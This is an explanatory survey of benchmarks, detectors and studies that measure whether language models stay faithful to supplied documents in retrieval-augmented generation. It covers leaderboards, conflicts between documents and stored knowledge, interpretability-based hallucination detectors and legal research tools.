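*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge labeled examples. People first label the hallucinations in several models' summaries of an article, or in answers based on it. The judge then uses these labels when it evaluates a new model's output from the same article. Many errors recur because they come from the same confusing passage, so the labels help the judge find them. FaithJudge agreed notably better with human judgments than earlier automatic methods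 did. It works only for articles that people have already annotated, so it suits a fixed test better than everyday use.

### The same method for facts about the world

Two well-known measures of factuality also split text into atomic claims but check them against sources the model was not given. FActScore (2023) evaluates biographies that a model has written from memory. One language model splits each biography into claims, and software finds relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article. Another model then decides whether these passages support each claim.

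The average share of supported claims in effect measures faithfulness to a Wikipedia article that the model was not given. It approximates factual accuracy reasonably well when the article is accurate and detailed, but a true claim missing from the article counts as an error. The average also does not account for how much a model wrote, so a response with five safe claims can score higher than one with fifty mostly correct claims.

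SAFE, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with web search. A language model splits an answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model sends several queries to Google and checks whether the results support the claim. If the council's website gave the price of the bridge as £4m, SAFE would count that figure as supported, but a faithfulness measure would not, because the price is missing from the article.

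The metric combines precision and recall to reward both accuracy and detail. Precision is the share of claims that search results support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a user would ideally want, and is capped at 1.

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.8. If K is 40, its recall is 0.5 and its score is about 0.62. With the same K, an answer consisting of one supported claim has a precision of 1 but a score of about 0.05. Choosing K requires judging how long a good answer should be.

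When SAFE and human annotators judged about 16,000 claims, they agreed on 72%. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The human labels used as the standard for automatic measures therefore also contain errors.

### How well automatic measures agree with people

A measure that works on one data set may fail on another, so researchers have combined many sets of human labels into larger tests. TRUE, from 2022, brings together 11 data sets, including summaries, dialogue and fact checking. Large entailment models and question-based measures did best. Combining them helped because they made different mistakes. The strongest question-based measure in TRUE used an entailment model to compare the two answers instead of counting shared words, which avoids penalizing an answer merely for its wording. This may explain why it did better than the question-based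 measure that had a correlation of 0.04 on the BBC summaries.

The MiniCheck paper introduced a similar collection, LLM-AggreFact, which concentrates on output from newer language models, including answers based on retrieved documents. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, because most claims are supported. If 90% of claims are supported, a checker that approves everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, and GPT-4 both reached about 75%, but MiniCheck did so at a small fraction of GPT-4's cost.

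Detectors look much worse on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models, where even the best were right only about half of the time. But FaithBench deliberately uses summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, because obvious errors don't need an expert to find them. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on every summary, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy must be 50%. The result shows that detectors are still unreliable on difficult cases, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail in ordinary use.

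#### Where annotators disagree

Some of the apparent errors in these tests may be disagreements about the labels. In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.67–0.73 for hallucination and 0.88–0.91 for whether a summary was true. Annotators agreed less about what an article supported than about the facts, even though they had the article in front of them. The tasks differed somewhat, since annotators marked particular words for hallucination but only chose true or false when judging the facts.

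In the same study, the hallucination rate can change with the number of annotators who must agree. All three marked at least one of the same words in about 1,530 of the 2,000 summaries by the four systems, a rate of 77%. If one annotator's mark is enough, the rate is apparently 93%, because 1,869 summaries had at least one marked hallucination and went on to the check for truth.

Annotators disagree more as summaries move further from the source's wording. *FEQA* found lower agreement on the freely worded BBC summaries than on those that copied more, and concluded that people also find errors harder to catch in such text. To judge a paraphrase, annotators must decide which inferences to allow, whereas they can check a copied sentence directly against the article.

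FaithBench's labels allow for this uncertainty. Its annotators could call a passage "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it, or "benign" if it was unsupported but a reader would accept or welcome it. They labelled the remaining errors "unwanted". In the bridge summary, an annotator might call 2027 questionable if unsure whether the article's date counted as part of the source. The £4m would be unwanted unless it was common knowledge. A yes-or-no measure cannot distinguish these cases, and no threshold will satisfy every reader.

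### Current results on faithfulness tests

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, maintains a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing. Vectara instructs each model to summarize an article using only the information in it, without inferring anything or adding its own knowledge. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that count as hallucinations. Refusals are excluded from this rate, so Vectara also reports how often each model produced a summary.

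By late 2025, the leading models were hard to tell apart on the original test of 1,000 articles. Vectara replaced it with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are technically complex, including extracts from device manuals. Hallucination rates rose sharply because the new test is harder. Most models had higher rates on the longer and more complex articles.

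When the new test launched, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures are a baseline for the new test and don't show how the best models of late 2026 perform.

Part of the difference between models could come from summary length. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of summaries with five claims will contain at least one unsupported claim, as will about 10% of those with ten. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which helps readers check for this, but its main ranking does not adjust for length.

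Detector errors matter most when the true rate of unfaithful text is low. Suppose that 3% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. The measured rate would be about 7%, and two-thirds of the flagged summaries would be faithful. A difference of a few points between models can therefore depend on the detector. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a rate of about 16% on the FaithJudge leaderboard, while GPT-4o's rate on the older leaderboard for news summaries was 1.5%. The two leaderboards used different articles, tasks and judging methods, so neither figure is the model's true hallucination rate.

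Google's FACTS Grounding test covers a wider range of requests about a supplied document. Language models judge first whether each response adequately answers the request, and then whether the document supports everything in it. The first stage removes the advantage of short, evasive answers, such as a copy of the document's opening sentence. Because of this stage, a response can also fail without containing a hallucination. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the top score, 83.6%, on the original 1,719-example version of the test.

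A second version replaced it in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) combines this version with tests of closed-book questions, web search and questions about images. Part of each test is private so that developers cannot train their models on it. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 led the Grounding test in March 2026 with 76.2%. The top score in 2024 was higher, but the difference does not show a decline because the test and its judges had changed.

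Small gaps between models on this test can also be due to chance. The Grounding test has 860 public examples, so a score of 76% on those alone has a margin of error of about three percentage points. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages the public and private results, which narrows the margin, and gives a 95% confidence interval for each score.

A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led the suite's tests of closed-book questions (78.9%) and web search (85.6%) in March 2026. The model that recalls the most facts is therefore not necessarily the one that stays closest to a source document.

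## Why do models depart from a source they have been given?

Hallucination here means content that the supplied source does not support. When the answer is in the input, missing or unrecalled training data cannot directly explain an error. Training can still contribute, because a model may have learned to add details that sources lack, and information stored during training can compete with information in the source.

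### Additions and contradictions

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models released in 2023. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, wrote overviews of businesses from data records and customer reviews, and summarized news articles. Annotators marked any words that the supplied text contradicted or did not support. The table shows the share of responses with at least one such error, calculated from the published counts.

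| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 5% | 32% | 29% |
| Business overviews | 28% | 84% | 69% |
| News summaries | 8% | 22% | 30% |

Additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions. For example, a model could claim that a restaurant accepted credit cards when the input had no information about payment. Some models also treated an empty field in a record as a "no", so they could turn a blank entry for outdoor seating into a claim that there was none. These errors resemble guesses in closed-book answers, since the model fills a gap with a detail that such texts usually contain.

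Contradictions need a different explanation. In one case, a source passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and put the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model had both ranges in its input but attached the wrong one to the best pictures, putting them between weeks 20 and 32.

Later models still make such errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models on the FaithJudge leaderboard, from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B.

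### Training examples that add facts

A summarization system learns from articles paired with reference summaries. If the references contain facts that the articles lack, the system learns to add facts too. For example, if a reference gives the year of an election and the article does not, the system can lower its training loss only by giving some probability to a year, which it has to guess or recall.

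The BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied fit this explanation, since the journalists' sentences contained unsupported content about as often as the summaries generated by systems trained on them. This is only a correlation, and a direct test would train the same system on article-summary pairs with and without the unsupported content and compare the results.

General chatbots learn from far more varied examples, which few developers publish, so outsiders cannot tell how much this cause contributes to the chatbots' errors. This cause would not explain the ultrasound error, in which the model added no fact from outside the source.

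### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

To test whether a model is using a document or what it learned in training, researchers change a fact in the document and see which answer the model gives. Early results disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models ignored an altered passage about 47% of the time, and a 2024 study in which they followed one about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name and left the rest of the passage unchanged, so other details still fitted the original answer. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference, although the studies also used different models.

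Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions from PopQA, placing one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In a second version, the model first answered the question without the false sentence, then saw that sentence presented as a new source that disagreed. A third test, on 100 of the questions, told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

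| | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

Without the sentence, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to override. But Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted 99% of the false answers even for the most popular third of subjects. Popularity mattered more once a model had given its own answer, with Claude then switching to the false one for 95% of the least popular subjects and 72% of the most popular. Models are therefore less likely to abandon facts that are common in training text when contradicted, and they also recall those facts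 more easily.

Even when a false sentence came alone, Llama resisted it more than the other models did. Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied how plausible the supplied passage was. They found answers that a model gave consistently, then supplied a passage that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model's answer was that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction might be that the planet's gravity made them, and an implausible one that a dance party did.

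When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with the model's usual answer. When told to rely on its own knowledge, it gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. The same model can therefore use stored knowledge when it should use the passage, and vice versa. Conflict with the model's usual answer had little effect on copying a sentence out of the passage.

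GPT-5.5 followed its instructions much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that test was easier. It used single sentences and open questions, while Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages and multiple-choice questions that included the model's usual answer among the options. They avoided free-text answers because a language model grading such answers was itself influenced by conflicts between the passage and its own knowledge.

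In ordinary use, documents mostly agree with what a model has learned, so it is hard to tell how much the model relies on recall. *MemoReason* (2026) tests this by filling the same document templates with either real or invented facts, keeping the structure and questions the same. Models did worse on the invented versions, so some of their apparent success at reading documents comes from already knowing the contents.

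### Relevant passages in long inputs

A model can also miss a passage because the input contains so much other text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the known problems of systems that answer from retrieved documents. In one form, called "lost in the middle", models tend to use information at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. Researchers can test for this by moving the same passage to different positions.

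The rise in errors with article length is weaker evidence. Niu and colleagues found 0.29 errors per summary for the shortest third of their articles and 0.44 for the longest third. But even the longest articles were a few pages, and longer articles may lead to longer summaries, which have more room for error. Errors did not rise with length in the answers or the business overviews.

Supplying more text does not necessarily help. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of questions answerable from the text hardly changed.

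### ReDeEP and RAGLens

Experiments with altered documents show which source determined an answer, but not how. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for the cause in the internal activity of Llama 2 7B while it generated responses from accurate documents. They calculated two scores for each generated token:

- **The external context score** measures use of the source. For each attention head, software finds the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention. It then compares the average of their vectors with the vector of the generated token.
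- **The parametric knowledge score** measures how much each feed-forward block changes the probabilities of the next token.

In hallucinated responses, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores on average than in faithful ones. Feed-forward blocks in the later layers had higher parametric scores. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be those that copy information from one token to another. In most cases, the heads had attended to the relevant text, but the model lost the information before it produced the answer.

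The researchers then disturbed the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward blocks. Each change lowered the probability of faithful responses more than the same change to other heads or blocks did. These parts therefore affect whether the model stays with a source, but the experiment does not establish how many ordinary hallucinations begin there.

The parametric score's name is also misleadingly specific, because the score measures any change that a feed-forward block makes to the prediction, whether or not the block is supplying a stored fact. Attention heads don't have fixed roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which heads that favored the document and heads that favored stored knowledge switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

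The ReDeEP detector combines the two scores, using weights α and β fitted to labeled examples:

hallucination score = α × (parametric knowledge scores) − β × (external context scores)

RAGLens, a later detector, makes no assumption about which parts of the model are responsible. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features, the kind Ferrando and colleagues used to study familiar names. For each feature, RAGLens records the highest activity anywhere in the response. It keeps the features most informative about human labels of hallucination and adds up their separate contributions to the estimated risk of hallucination.

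The table compares the two detectors by AUROC (0.5 is chance). Dolly is a second set of labeled responses to accurate documents.

| | Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| RAGLens | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Some of the features have a recognizable meaning. One in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" in a response to a text that mentions no one's age. RAGLens also recognized unfaithful text much better than the same models did when asked to judge it. A model can therefore contain a signal that its output departs from the source without using that signal.

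How well RAGLens works depends on its training examples. With Llama 2 7B, a version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on AggreFact, a set of summaries. A version trained on AggreFact scored 0.53 on RAGTruth, which is close to chance.

Detecting an error also did not guarantee that the model would correct it. Xiong and colleagues had Llama 2 7B revise 450 responses after RAGLens highlighted the suspicious words. According to GPT-4o, the share with hallucinations fell only from 38% to 34%. In a sample of 45, human annotators found a larger drop, from 71% to 56%.

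### Retrieval as a remedy for missing knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation is the most direct remedy for a fact that is missing from a model's weights, but it works only if the search finds the fact and the model uses it. To separate these two conditions, Joren and colleagues call the supplied text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

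Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 hand-labeled examples, so the researchers used it to classify three larger question sets. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, it classified the text as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

When the text was sufficient, the larger models usually answered correctly, but when they failed, they gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. When the text was insufficient, leading models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly, but they also gave many wrong answers. They reached the correct answers by recalling them from training, combining partial information with what they already knew, or guessing between a few options.

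Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, since the documents let the models answer more questions. But Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident, even when it doesn't contain the answer. If so, a model that would otherwise have abstained could hallucinate after a failed search.

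An irrelevant document can also interfere with recall. Jeripity Venkata cites a study of six models. In more than 60% of cases, adding text to a question made the models disregard an answer they had stored, whether or not the text was relevant.

Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to abstain by combining the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

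### Legal research tools

Law is a demanding test of retrieval, because a lawyer needs a correct statement and a source that supports it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases and generate an answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so their rates combine factuality with a form of faithfulness. They classed refusals and correct statements without a citation as incomplete.

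| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | About 17% | About 33% | About 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinations* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports a rate of 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. All three tools did better, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary. The tools also left more questions unanswered. Direct answers from Westlaw and Practical Law were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

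The causes overlap, and the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which extracts the model received. Still, Lexis+ AI often retrieved the wrong documents, whereas Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant ones and misread them. A better search would not have prevented one of Westlaw's errors. Its tool stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

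*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The questions concerned the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

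The rate per claim was far lower. Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about the GDPR were hallucinated, but each of its answers contained about 18 claims. No search method was best for every model. When the search matched meaning instead of keywords, GPT-5's rates rose to 36% and 22%, while GPT-4's fell.

These figures do not show a trend since 2024, because the researchers built their own systems and asked different questions. Errors continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count depends on how many people use these tools and how carefully they check the output, as well as how often the tools are wrong. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

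### Faithful answers from false documents

When GPT-5.5 repeats a false sentence about a film's director, its answer is faithful to the source but factually wrong. Retrieval carries this risk because the web and even professional databases contain errors and outdated statements. Providing "sufficient context", as Joren and colleagues define it, doesn't prevent such errors, because their definition allows the plausible answer in the text to be false.

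Two answers from the legal study show the difference between faithfulness and factuality. Both presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overturned the case it came from, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in 2022. The first answer relied on a later case that described *Casey* and had not itself been overturned, so it was faithful to its source but wrong about current law. The second, from Ask Practical Law AI, cited three articles that all discussed the reversal. It was both unfaithful and false, and reading the sources properly would have corrected it.

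Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge can protect it from false documents, as it did for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini in Jeripity Venkata's test. But every document in that test was false, and the same instruction might also lead a model to reject a correct report that a company has a new chief executive, because its training text names the previous one. To distinguish a false document from a correct one, a model needs evidence about the document, such as its date, its author or whether other sources agree with it.
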